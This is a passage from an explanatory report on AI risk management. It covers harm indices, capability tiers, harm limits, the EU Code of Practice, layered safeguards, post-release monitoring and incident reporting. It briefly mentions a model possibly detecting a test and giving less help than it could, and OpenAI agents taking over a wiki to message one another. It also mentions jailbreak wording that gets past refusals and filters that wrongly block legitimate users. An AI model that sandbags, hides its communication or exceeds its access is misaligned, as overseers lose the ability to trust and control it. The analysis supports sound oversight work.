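Political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51. The score's formula is an average, although Vei and colleagues describe the score as a measure of concentration. A harm that falls entirely on the lowest-ranked group scores only 0.06, even though it is as concentrated as possible.

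The result therefore depends on who ranks highest. Vei and colleagues' illustrative order puts artists at the bottom, the general public at the top, and government just above vulnerable groups. Severity depends only on which group is harmed, so a nuisance to the general public counts for more than the death of a worker. The researchers stress that users can choose their own order, and show that the ranking of harms barely changes after up to five random swaps between neighbouring groups. But at the extremes, the score for political and economic harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on the order, so the incident data hardly constrain it.

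*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a larger database, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, with 1,498 incidents. The tracker gives each incident three ratings from 0 to 5 on each of ten kinds of harm, one each for direct, indirect and inferred harm. This removes the problem of ranking people. The paper combines the three sets of ratings using a Lorenz zonoid. A Lorenz curve shows how unequally a population shares something such as income, the Gini index reduces the curve to one number, and a zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once.

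For each kind of harm, they count the incidents at each severity level from 1 to 5 and measure how unevenly the incidents are spread over the levels. The difficulty is that the index is high when nearly all the incidents are at one level, whichever level that is. The main index would be 0.4619 whether every incident was rated 1 or every incident was rated 5.

Environmental harm comes first in Giudici and colleagues' ranking, with 0.4612, because almost every incident in the database has the lowest positive rating for it, as one would expect of a collection full of scams and deepfakes. Malicious content comes last, although it has the highest score for direct harm when the researchers apply AIH to the same data. They warn that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity or prevalence. They still suggest that a high value makes a harm a candidate for closer attention, but it is hard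 to see why, given how the index works.

The data would still be flawed with a better index. An incident gets into a database when somebody notices it, connects it to AI and writes it up, so the counts partly reflect what journalists find interesting. The counts also can't be turned into rates, because nobody knows how many uses went well. Of the 1,498 incidents, 567 involve malicious actors. Overreliance, lost skills and lost jobs would mostly fall under two other headings: the way people interact with AI, which has only 42 incidents, and social, economic and environmental harm, which has 24. The 10,000 extra hospital stays would probably add nothing to either database, because nobody could write a report about any one of them.

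## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and what safeguards change

An estimate of 10,000 extra hospital stays a year doesn't tell the assistant's maker whether to go on selling it. For that, the company needs a criterion, preferably one it wrote down before it saw the number. ISO leaves medical device makers to set their own criteria, and AI companies have mostly done the same. There are three main kinds:

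- **Capability tiers:** the model may go on sale if it can't yet do certain dangerous things, or if it can but has strong enough safeguards.
- **Limits on expected harm:** the model may go on sale if the estimated damage stays below a fixed amount.
- **Comparison with existing models:** the model may go on sale if it adds little to the risk from models that people can already use.

These criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same model. The assistant might not reach any dangerous tier but still exceed a harm limit because so many people use it. A model that exceeds the limit might also be no worse than its competitors.

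### Capability tiers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use tiers for their most severe risks. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's tiers come from the September 2025 version of its framework, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
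|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two tiers, for help with known weapons and with new ones | High for helping novices make known threats, Critical for helping experts create new ones | One tier, for help that adds "expected harm at severe scale" |
| Cyberattacks | None | High and Critical | One tier, again for added harm at severe scale |
| AI research | AI doubles the pace of progress, or could replace the company's researchers | Progress about five times faster for several months | Substantially faster progress |

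Anthropic has a further tier for AI systems that could carry out sabotage inside organisations that rely on them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open new routes.

Before release, a company can check whether a model has reached a capability tier without forecasting how many criminals will use it. It can also act before proving that the model has reached the tier. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra and decided it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and can interrupt risky activity.

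Tiers don't help a company decide about a risk it hasn't set a tier for. Two models released in April 2026 were tested on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 at first and in 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. OpenAI classified its model as High, added safeguards and started a programme of access for trusted users. Anthropic's policy had no cyber tier, so its model's stronger results triggered nothing under it.

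The wording of a tier can also cause problems. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes Anthropic's admission in April 2026 that, read literally, its upper biological threshold covered "many models already". Anthropic thought the literal reading missed the risk it had in mind, and rewrote the threshold in May. The new version is clearer because it depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a rare specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. But a company that rewrites a threshold once its models may have crossed the old one should have to show that the new threshold is better, and not just harder to cross.

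Anthropic's threshold for AI research is particularly hard to measure, because someone has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI. On 5 November 2026, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Four days later, Anthropic wrote that its newest model had probably not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.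 Acting on expectations gives an earlier warning, but outsiders can't easily check them.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common tier that outsiders could check from benchmark scores: progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Three months at that rate would produce 15 months of progress, a gain of 12 months. A year at double speed, Anthropic's threshold, also gains 12 months, but a field that moved steadily at double speed would cross that threshold without ever reaching the common tier.

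Companies also have to say how good the safeguards must be once a model reaches a tier. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's framework is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify the level of assurance. Without such a standard, two companies could put the same ability in the same tier and then accept very different amounts of remaining risk.

### Limits on expected harm

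A harm limit would close that gap, because it applies to the damage that remains after safeguards. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours works this way. If airlines fly one type of aircraft for 50 million hours a year, they should expect one such failure every 20 years. Engineers can choose any design that meets the limit, and passengers can compare the remaining risk with other risks they take.

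Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from how often parts fail and how they can fail together, then check their calculations against decades of flight records. An AI company has no comparable list of parts, and it would need a much stricter rate. If the assistant caused a disaster once in a billion conversations, its users would suffer five disasters a week. A sensible limit for the assistant therefore has to apply to total harm rather than harm per use.

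*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries this for cyberattacks. It starts with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and calculates that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the added cost to the paper's reference line of $1 billion, the company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. By these estimates, keeping the model inside the company is the only option that clearly meets the limit. Access for vetted customers might meet it if audits showed that criminals rarely got through the vetting or stole accounts.

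This calculation has two strengths. It accounts for who can use a model, which a tier based only on ability doesn't, so the same model can pass or fail depending on access. It also counts small harms. Common crimes such as phishing, in which criminals trick people with fake messages, account for 73% of the $68 billion.

The $1 billion limit is harder to defend. The researchers take it from a California law on catastrophic risk, where it refers to damage from a single incident. They apply it to a year's total from a huge number of separate crimes, and they acknowledge the mismatch. It is also only 0.2% of the estimated baseline, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so no one could tell from crime statistics whether a company had kept to the limit. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own judgements, which they offer as illustrations.

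They therefore recommend using harm estimates to decide where to set the tiers, not to approve or block a release directly. A model would reach their suggested lowest cyber tier by completing the full 32-step attack at least once within a fixed computing budget. They also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run isn't enough. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the requirement doesn't prevent this. A model could also miss the tier by chance, since one with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

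For biological weapons, the researchers concluded that there was too little evidence for any numerical estimate. The formula requires the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm from each. There have been effectively no successful sophisticated attacks in modern times, so experts have to guess all three and can't check their guesses against a historical record.

Models already score near the maximum on written questions about planning, but nobody has a shared, repeatable test that covers the whole process through to physical work. Anthropic's trials come closest. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below Anthropic's warning threshold of 2. Its next model appeared slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so the whole pattern could be due to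 chance. The later model could also have detected the test and given less help than it could.

Even a reliable figure for help with planning wouldn't be enough to estimate the total risk. If most attackers fail at the laboratory work, better plans may hardly change how many succeed. But tools that automate laboratory work could make that work easier, and the researchers found no good measurements of how quickly this is happening. They only describe the evidence a future limit would need. For now, companies have to rely on tiers for this risk and can't say how much expected harm their tiers allow.

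### What the Code requires

Under Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, providers must write acceptance criteria for each systemic risk they identify. For the four named risks (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), the criteria must include risk tiers. Providers define the tiers by what a model can do, and may also use its tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level, so that providers always have a next tier to watch for. Providers must also explain why their criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

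They also have to leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, testers have underestimated it, or safeguards fail. For example, a provider might set a tier at a score of 50% on some set of tasks. If outside testers usually get 10 points more out of its models than its own staff do, and updates are likely to add another 5 before the next assessment, the provider should treat a score of 35% as reaching the tier. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, but it does mention the accuracy of similar past assessments, which a provider could look up in its own records.

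A provider may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule is firm, but the provider decides what "acceptable" means.

The rules are looser for every other systemic risk. If tiers don't suit the risk, the provider can use "other appropriate" criteria, which don't have to be measurable or include a level that the model hasn't reached. Most diffuse harms that count as systemic fall under this provision. The flexibility is reasonable, since nobody knows what a capability tier for gradual loss of skill would look like. But a provider could write that it "takes overreliance seriously and responds appropriately", and no evidence could show that it had broken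 that criterion.

A better criterion would specify what the assistant's maker must rule out. The company could commit to comparing office workers every year, and accept the risk only if the results rule out a fall in unaided writing skill of more than a tenth of a standard deviation. A trial with about 1,600 people in each group would usually be large enough to do this if there were no real fall. If the company only had to find "no significant harm", it would be more likely to pass with a smaller study. The criterion should also cover what happens until the first results arrive, such as keeping the assistant's drafting features out of schools.

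Companies currently deal with many of these harms outside their tiers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarifies requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, and adds controls for when its models take physical actions on their own. OpenAI argues that persuasion doesn't meet its framework's definition of severe harm, and handles it through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society has to provide part of the answer, but thinks OpenAI should still track the capability. The Code supports his view, since harmful manipulation is one of its four named risks. A provider that follows the Code therefore needs tiers for manipulation somewhere, even if its main framework has none.

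### Comparison with models already on sale

The easiest criterion to apply is that a new model should be no more dangerous than the last one. This saves repeating work when little has changed, and people already have some experience of the older model. But small increases can compound even when no single release looks alarming. If each of twelve releases raises the risk by 5%, the total rises by about 80% (1.05^12 ≈ 1.80).

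Appendix 2 of the Code contains a comparison of this kind. A provider can skip independent outside evaluations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The new model must meet three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to come about.
2. Its scores on simple benchmarks are no higher, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
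3. It has no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards or more access to tools, that would materially increase the risk.

Whether these rules permit the chain of twelve depends on which models can serve as the reference. A reference model must have gone on sale before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have been through the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. A model that took the shortcut has skipped part of that assessment, so on the most natural reading it can't be the reference for the next model. The provider would have to keep comparing new releases with the last one it fully assessed. The third release would then be 16% riskier than the reference and the twelfth 80% riskier, which is hard to call minor.

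A provider could still get round this, because the Code has no figure for a "material" increase. A provider could also fully assess every release, which would make each acceptable model a valid reference for the next. For the four named risks, the increases would eventually bring a model to a tier, though the provider wrote that tier and can revise it. A diffuse harm may have no tier, so a provider might choose "not materially worse than our previous model" as its criterion, and all twelve releases would pass. The provider would have to justify this criterion to the AI Office, but the Code doesn't clearly forbid it.

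The remedy is to measure every release against the same reference model and set a limit on the total increase in risk. If the assistant's maker allowed a total increase of 20% over its 2026 model, three releases that were each 5% riskier than the last would pass, and the fourth would not. The company should also compare total harm, since a model that is 5% riskier per user but has twice as many users causes 2.1 times the harm.

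Some providers reply that they control only the risk they add. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a company that withholds its own may do little for public safety. The Code accepts this reasoning in one place, where it exempts providers from protecting a model against theft if a more capable one is freely available to download. Anthropic argues more broadly in its policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

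This argument has changed what Anthropic promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It does commit to delay a highly capable model where necessary if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures.

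The reply is right about what one company can achieve, but it fails when every company can use it. Suppose ten companies sell similar assistants, and if any one closed, its users would move to the other nine. Each company can truthfully say that its own product adds almost no harm, however much the ten cause together. A regulator can act on all ten at once, so it has no reason to accept the argument from any of them.

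Anthropic's policy has some protection against abuse of the argument. If the company relies on it, it must still report the absolute level of risk, compare its safeguards with its competitors', and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and an independent trust must also approve the decision when the argument plays a major role. In November 2026, its chief executive called for laws that would require risk assessments and slow the most advanced development across the industry, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company also postponed a model on its own, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. A company can therefore do more than match its competitors, although a six-week delay is a much smaller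 sacrifice than a permanent one.

### One user in 50,000

A limit on harm can apply to each person's risk or to the total harm across society. For example, 10,000 extra hospital stays a year among 500 million users is one stay for every 50,000 users. Most people would probably accept that risk for something they use every day, but a health minister might not accept 10,000 more admissions.

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses limits on the risk to an individual that show why the two views differ. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggests that no activity should expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator has to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

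These limits concern deaths, so they don't apply directly to hospital stays. Even if each stay counted as a death, a risk of 1 in 50,000 would fall in the middle band. But HSE developed its limits for hazards such as chemical plants. If 2,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by it, the plant kills one person every five years on average. The same individual risk among 500 million users would mean 50,000 deaths a year, and even the "broadly acceptable" level would mean 500.

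HSE has a separate limit for harm to society. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This limit is useful for explosions, but it wouldn't count any of the hospital stays the assistant causes, because they happen one at a time in different places. A product with diffuse harms can therefore meet both limits and still do a great deal of damage, so the assessor also needs a limit on the total harm per year.

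A limit on the total isn't enough either, because the harm may fall on a small group. If all 10,000 cases are among the 25 million heaviest users, their risk is 1 in 2,500. In a more extreme case, a feature might give each of 100 very vulnerable people a 1 in 10 chance of ending up in hospital in a given year. That is only about ten cases a year, too few to noticeably change the total, but few people would consider it fair to those 100. The assessor should apply the individual limit to the group at greatest risk and the societal limit to everyone together.

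The benefits matter too, but comparing total benefits with total harm can be misleading. Suppose the assistant is worth $100 a year to each user, or $50 billion in total, and each hospital stay does $50,000 worth of harm, or $500 million in total. The benefits are a hundred times greater than the harm, and on that basis the company could justify ignoring almost any safety problem.

HSE takes a more useful approach and considers whether the next safeguard is worth its cost. If the company could spend $20 million on retraining the model and prevent 2,000 hospital stays, avoiding $100 million of harm, it should do so however popular the assistant is. If it could prevent the same stays only by limiting everyone's use, at a cost to users of $5 billion, it could reasonably refuse and look for a better safeguard.

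Neither calculation shows who gains and who loses. A widow who loses her savings to a scam gets nothing in return, even though the assistant saved millions of other people an hour a week. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain in its regular risk reports whether the benefits justify the catastrophic risks. A similar explanation for diffuse harms should identify who benefits and who bears the losses.

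### Design, guard and warning

The assistant's maker can reduce a risk in roughly the same order as a pump's maker, first through design, then guards, then warnings, with help from people outside the company.

| Safeguard | Example for the assistant | What it reduces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to training | The model agrees less often with users who are wrong | The hazard | Users find a trick that brings the behaviour back |
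| Limits on tools | It can't send an email without approval | The hazard | Users approve without reading |
| Filters and monitoring | A second model blocks requests for help with weapons | Exposure | Disguised requests get through, and innocent ones don't |
| Staged access | Vetted security experts get a new model first | Exposure | Criminals steal or buy accounts |
| Warnings | A notice that the assistant makes mistakes | Vulnerability | People stop noticing it |
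| Preparation by society | Banks delay unusual transfers | Vulnerability | It takes time, and others pay for it |

The order is less reliable for AI than for pumps. Fixing key bounce removes the fault from every pump with the new software, but a model trained to refuse dangerous requests usually still has the knowledge, and someone may find wording that gets past the refusal. Refusal training is therefore more like a guard than a design change. Removing dangerous material from the training data, or leaving out a tool, comes closer to making the product safer by design.

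Commitment 5 of the Code requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them and to suit the way the provider releases the model. The second requirement matters most for models that people can download. The provider's filters run on its own computers, so anyone who downloads the model can use it without them and can also retrain it to stop refusing requests.

Even an accurate filter can block many harmless conversations. Suppose one in a million of the assistant's conversations, or 5,000 a week, is a serious attempt to get dangerous help. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of the rest would stop 4,500 dangerous conversations and 5 million harmless ones each week. The people wrongly blocked would include biology students and engineers trying to repair the flaw they were asking about. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by exempting trusted users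 from some of its filters. This helps legitimate specialists, but it also gives attackers more reason to steal their accounts.

A safeguard can also hide the hazard it was meant to reduce. The Code gives the case of training a model on examples of bad behaviour, which can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. The assessor should look for such effects before concluding that the safeguard reduces risk.

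Filters help least with diffuse harms. A user can become too dependent through many flattering replies, each acceptable by itself, so a filter has no single reply to block. Changing the model's training is more promising because it slightly alters every conversation. Staged access can help if the company releases a feature to some regions first and uses the others for comparison. The people around the user can also do a lot. An employer who has junior staff write some drafts unaided protects their skills whichever assistant they use, and a bank that phones before sending a large transfer might save a customer's money even if several AI companies' safeguards have failed.

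How well society prepares also matters for the worst risks. For new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and give governments recommendations for early detection and response. This is sensible, but a company shouldn't count a detection system in its risk assessment until somebody has built it.

### How much risk remains

Companies often combine several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Suppose the assistant has three layers (training to refuse, a filter on requests and a filter on answers) and each misses 10% of dangerous attempts. If the failures are independent, the share that gets through all three is

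$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001 = 0.1\%$$

Of 5,000 attempts a week, 5 would succeed.

But the layers may share a weakness. All three might have learned from similar examples, for instance, so that a request in an unusual language fools them all. Suppose a tenth of each layer's failures are of this kind. Then 1% of attempts get past everything at once. For each layer to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 9.1% of the other attempts, and these failures are independent:

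$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.091^3 \approx 0.011 = 1.1\%$$

More than 50 attempts a week would now succeed, about eleven times as many as before, although each layer works as well as it did. A fourth layer with the same shared weakness would barely help, because the 1% would still get through. The company would do better to replace one layer with something that fails for different reasons, such as a human check on who can use the model's most dangerous abilities.

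Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking an account after a few suspicious requests could therefore reduce risk more than a slightly better filter. In practice, attempts aren't independent. Once somebody finds a trick that works, others can copy it, and the miss rate for that trick may be close to 100% until the company responds. A miss rate measured last month doesn't account for tricks found since then.

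For this reason, providers who follow the Code have to test how well their safeguards work under attack and consider how likely they are to weaken. The more a provider relies on a safeguard to call the risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it has to test it. The assessor then compares the remaining risk with the original criterion, including its margin. If the assistant was acceptable only because the company assumed 0.1% would get through, and the result is 1.1%, the company has to repeat the process.

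Gradual loss of skill doesn't involve attempts that a safeguard could block, so the company can't use a miss rate to estimate the residual risk. It can retrain the assistant to coach users instead of writing everything for them, but it has to wait a year for the comparison of office workers to measure the residual risk and show whether it meets the company's own criterion.

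## Monitoring use and incidents after release

A company approves a model partly on assumptions about what will happen once people use it. It might assume that 0.1% of dangerous requests will get past its safeguards, that 5% of users will spend hours a day with the model, and that people will read an email before approving it. To check these assumptions, the company has to find out who uses the model, for what, and with what effect.

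*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts post-release data into three kinds: where the model has been built in and how much it is used, what people do with each application, and what impacts and incidents occur. The assistant's developer knows which firms pay for its model and can study conversations in its own app. It knows much less about what happens on a housing charity's advice line, and it usually hears about harm only when somebody complains.

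### The Code's monitoring methods

Providers who follow the Code must monitor a model after release to check whether its risks are still acceptable. Measure 3.5 gives eleven example methods, which differ a lot in what they can find.

| Methods | What they mostly find | Value for diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|
| Incident forms, anonymous reporting channels, records of broken usage rules | Events that somebody noticed | Low, unless someone adds the reports up |
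| Bug bounties (payments for reporting faults), community tests and leaderboards | Faults in the model | Low, because they don't show how many people a fault reaches |
| Monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden reasoning | Signs of dangerous behaviour | Low |
| User feedback | Complaints and annoyances | Some |
| Watching public forums, social media, software repositories and known malware | New tricks and patterns of misuse | Some |
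| Regular talks with affected groups | Harm to people who may never have used the model | Good for discovering a harm, poor for measuring it |
| Privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs | How often something happens in conversations | Good, within the conversation |
| Support for outside research | Effects on people's lives | Best, but slow |

Providers must take these examples into account but can choose among them, so a company could rely mainly on methods that catch single events. User feedback can be misleading, because if an assistant agrees too readily with its users, they may give the highest ratings to the replies that harm them most.

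Measure 3.5 also requires providers to monitor the model inside their own products, but it has no similar requirement for products that others build on the model, such as the charity's advice line.

### Analysing conversations without reading them

To learn what people use an assistant for, a company has to analyse conversations that may mention illnesses, debts and affairs. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses an AI model to summarise conversations and group similar ones. Analysts see a description of each group, so they can study patterns without reading individual chats. A description can still reveal something private if the model copies a detail from one conversation. *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for such leaks.

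Microsoft's researchers took similar precautions in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's conversations with Bing Copilot changed over time. Automatic filters removed details such as phone numbers and email addresses before the researchers received the data. AI classifiers then labelled the conversations, and the researchers analysed only the labels and simple measures such as sentence length. Every figure they published covers more than 200 users.

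This kind of analysis works well for common behaviour but less well for rare behaviour. If the assistant's maker analysed a random one in a thousand of its conversations, the sample would contain 5 million a week. Behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 500 times, and chance would rarely move that count by more than 10%. But behaviour that occurs once in a million would appear about five times, so the company could easily mistake a real doubling for chance.

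Privacy rules can also hide the people at greatest risk. If every figure had to cover more than 200 users and a feature endangered only 100 very vulnerable ones, those 100 could never appear as a separate group.

A provider can analyse only the conversations that pass through its own computers, so it cannot see how people use open-weight models that they download and run themselves. In the scam on the widow, each of the three companies could at best find its own part. Logs also don't show what happens after the user closes the app. If a junior employee asks for a letter and gets a good one, the conversation looks the same whether she learned from it or is slowly losing the ability to write her own.

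Researchers can study the use of several companies' products by asking users for their chat histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT or Gemini histories that volunteers shared through a data company in return for payment. People who agree to share their histories may differ from those who refuse, particularly if their conversations are embarrassing, but neither OpenAI nor Google could study both products from its own logs.

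### Deadlines for serious incidents

Under Commitment 9 of the Code, providers must send the EU's AI Office an initial report on any serious incident involving their model. The deadline depends on what the incident led to.

| Deadline | Result of the incident |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model |
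| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights |

The reporting period begins when the provider learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must then submit a final report within 60 days, with an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns found through monitoring.

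Reporting deadlines run from when a provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that monitors less carefully may have a later deadline. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI reported it to the European Commission, but TNW notes that no deadline clearly applied because nobody had shown any measurable harm. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened.

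None of these deadlines would apply to 10,000 extra hospital stays a year, because the company could not connect its assistant to any particular patient.

### What happens when assessors judge incidents one at a time

Gomez and colleagues tested whether reporting criteria would identify the intended incidents. They wrote eight criteria, drawing on AI laws and on practice in fields such as public health and finance. An assessor applies them in order, checking, among other things, whether AI helped cause the incident, whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, how severe the harm is on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether it crosses borders. A few kinds of incident, such as help with biological weapons or the theft of a model, call for escalation before anyone has been hurt. Finally, the assessor escalates the incident for international coordination, sends an alert or discards it.

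The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents, considered what evidence was available at different times, and varied the details to see which changes affected the outcome. They escalated five incidents, sent alerts for two and discarded three. A state-sponsored cyberattack met the conditions for immediate escalation. They discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. They also discarded a case in which a user carried out a school shooting after OpenAI's systems had flagged his violent conversations. OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities, but the criteria only cover harm that AI helps cause, and in this case AI was only a possible source of warning.

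Ten incidents are too few to show how reliable the criteria are, especially since the researchers chose the incidents and both wrote and applied the criteria. Their comparison with existing laws is more useful. They found that the EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI mostly require harm to have occurred, and that neither has a working rule for assessing related incidents together. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk systems, describes incident reporting as an early warning system that can help authorities identify harmful patterns. But authorities can't identify a pattern of mild incidents if providers discard them all instead of reporting them.

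The clearest example is Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed a 24-hour period in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). This was the average for that day, or about 160,000 images in total, although Gomez and colleagues call it the peak rate.

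Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but their framework normally requires a score of at least 4 to escalate a case. An assessor who judged the images separately could therefore discard all 160,000. The researchers escalated the case because they grouped the images by shared cause and judged them together.

Their paper is inconsistent about the total, though. In one place, it rates the images together at severity 4 or 5. In another, it rates them no higher than 3 for any single type of harm, because the scale has no suitable descriptions for distress or loss of dignity. Adding cases together may therefore not be enough unless the severity scale covers the harm they share.

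### Adding incidents together

Under the rules that accompany the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), EU financial firms already have to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause. One of the thresholds for a major incident is 100,000 affected clients. Suppose a faulty update causes three outages at a bank, and each affects 40,000 different clients. No single outage reaches the threshold, but together they affect 120,000 clients.

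The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows a provider to put several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period, but only if each is serious on its own. This reduces paperwork but doesn't help anyone notice a large number of mild incidents.

The bank rule would help with cases like Grok but would be hard to apply to harms that never stop. All the assistant's invented references arguably have the same root cause, so the company would pass almost any threshold within hours and stay above it. Gomez and colleagues propose handling such harms the way payment firms handle fraud, by tracking losses continuously and escalating when they exceed a set tolerance. AI companies could do the same for signs of psychological harm, once they had agreed on categories and collected enough data to know what was normal.

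An alarm that responds only to unusual changes would not go off if a harm had always been high or had risen slowly from one release to the next, so the company also has to keep checking total harm against the fixed limit it set before release.

### How drug regulators search for patterns

Drug regulators can find side effects that nobody thought to set a threshold for. *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance* (2025) explains that the FDA combines mandatory reports from drug companies with voluntary reports from health professionals and patients. The World Health Organization keeps a global database of such reports, VigiBase. Analysts search these collections for drugs and medical problems that appear together more often than expected.

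*SurVigilance* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including the proportional reporting ratio, which is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver damage, compared with 10,000 of 1 million reports about all other drugs. The shares are 5% and 1%, so the ratio is 5. This gives the regulator a reason to investigate a problem that each doctor may have seen only once. It doesn't prove that the drug damages the liver, since a news story may have prompted doctors to report liver damage.

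To do this for AI, regulators would need to know, among other things, how many people use each product and how much they use it. Drug reports lack this information too (*Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions*, 2025), so the ratio compares shares of reports instead. This wouldn't work as well for AI, because popular assistants may have the same faults. If 5% of the reports about every assistant mentioned delusions, each assistant would have a ratio of 1 and none would stand out. Only the providers have the usage figures that regulators would need to find out whether such a harm was growing faster than use.

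Reports also need to use the same case definition so that they can be added together. OpenAI counts users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic counts conversations with the potential for "disempowerment". Gomez and colleagues point out that these categories overlap but are not the same.

Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok posted varied widely, even though anyone on X could see the images. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports an estimate of 3 million over that period from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. That is about 11,400 an hour, well above Oh's figure. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated 1.8 million, but counted only images of women.

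The campaign group also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million, so about 100 images in the sample must have shown children. Sampling error alone gives a plausible range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes "at least" 23,000, but the sample does not establish that figure as a minimum.

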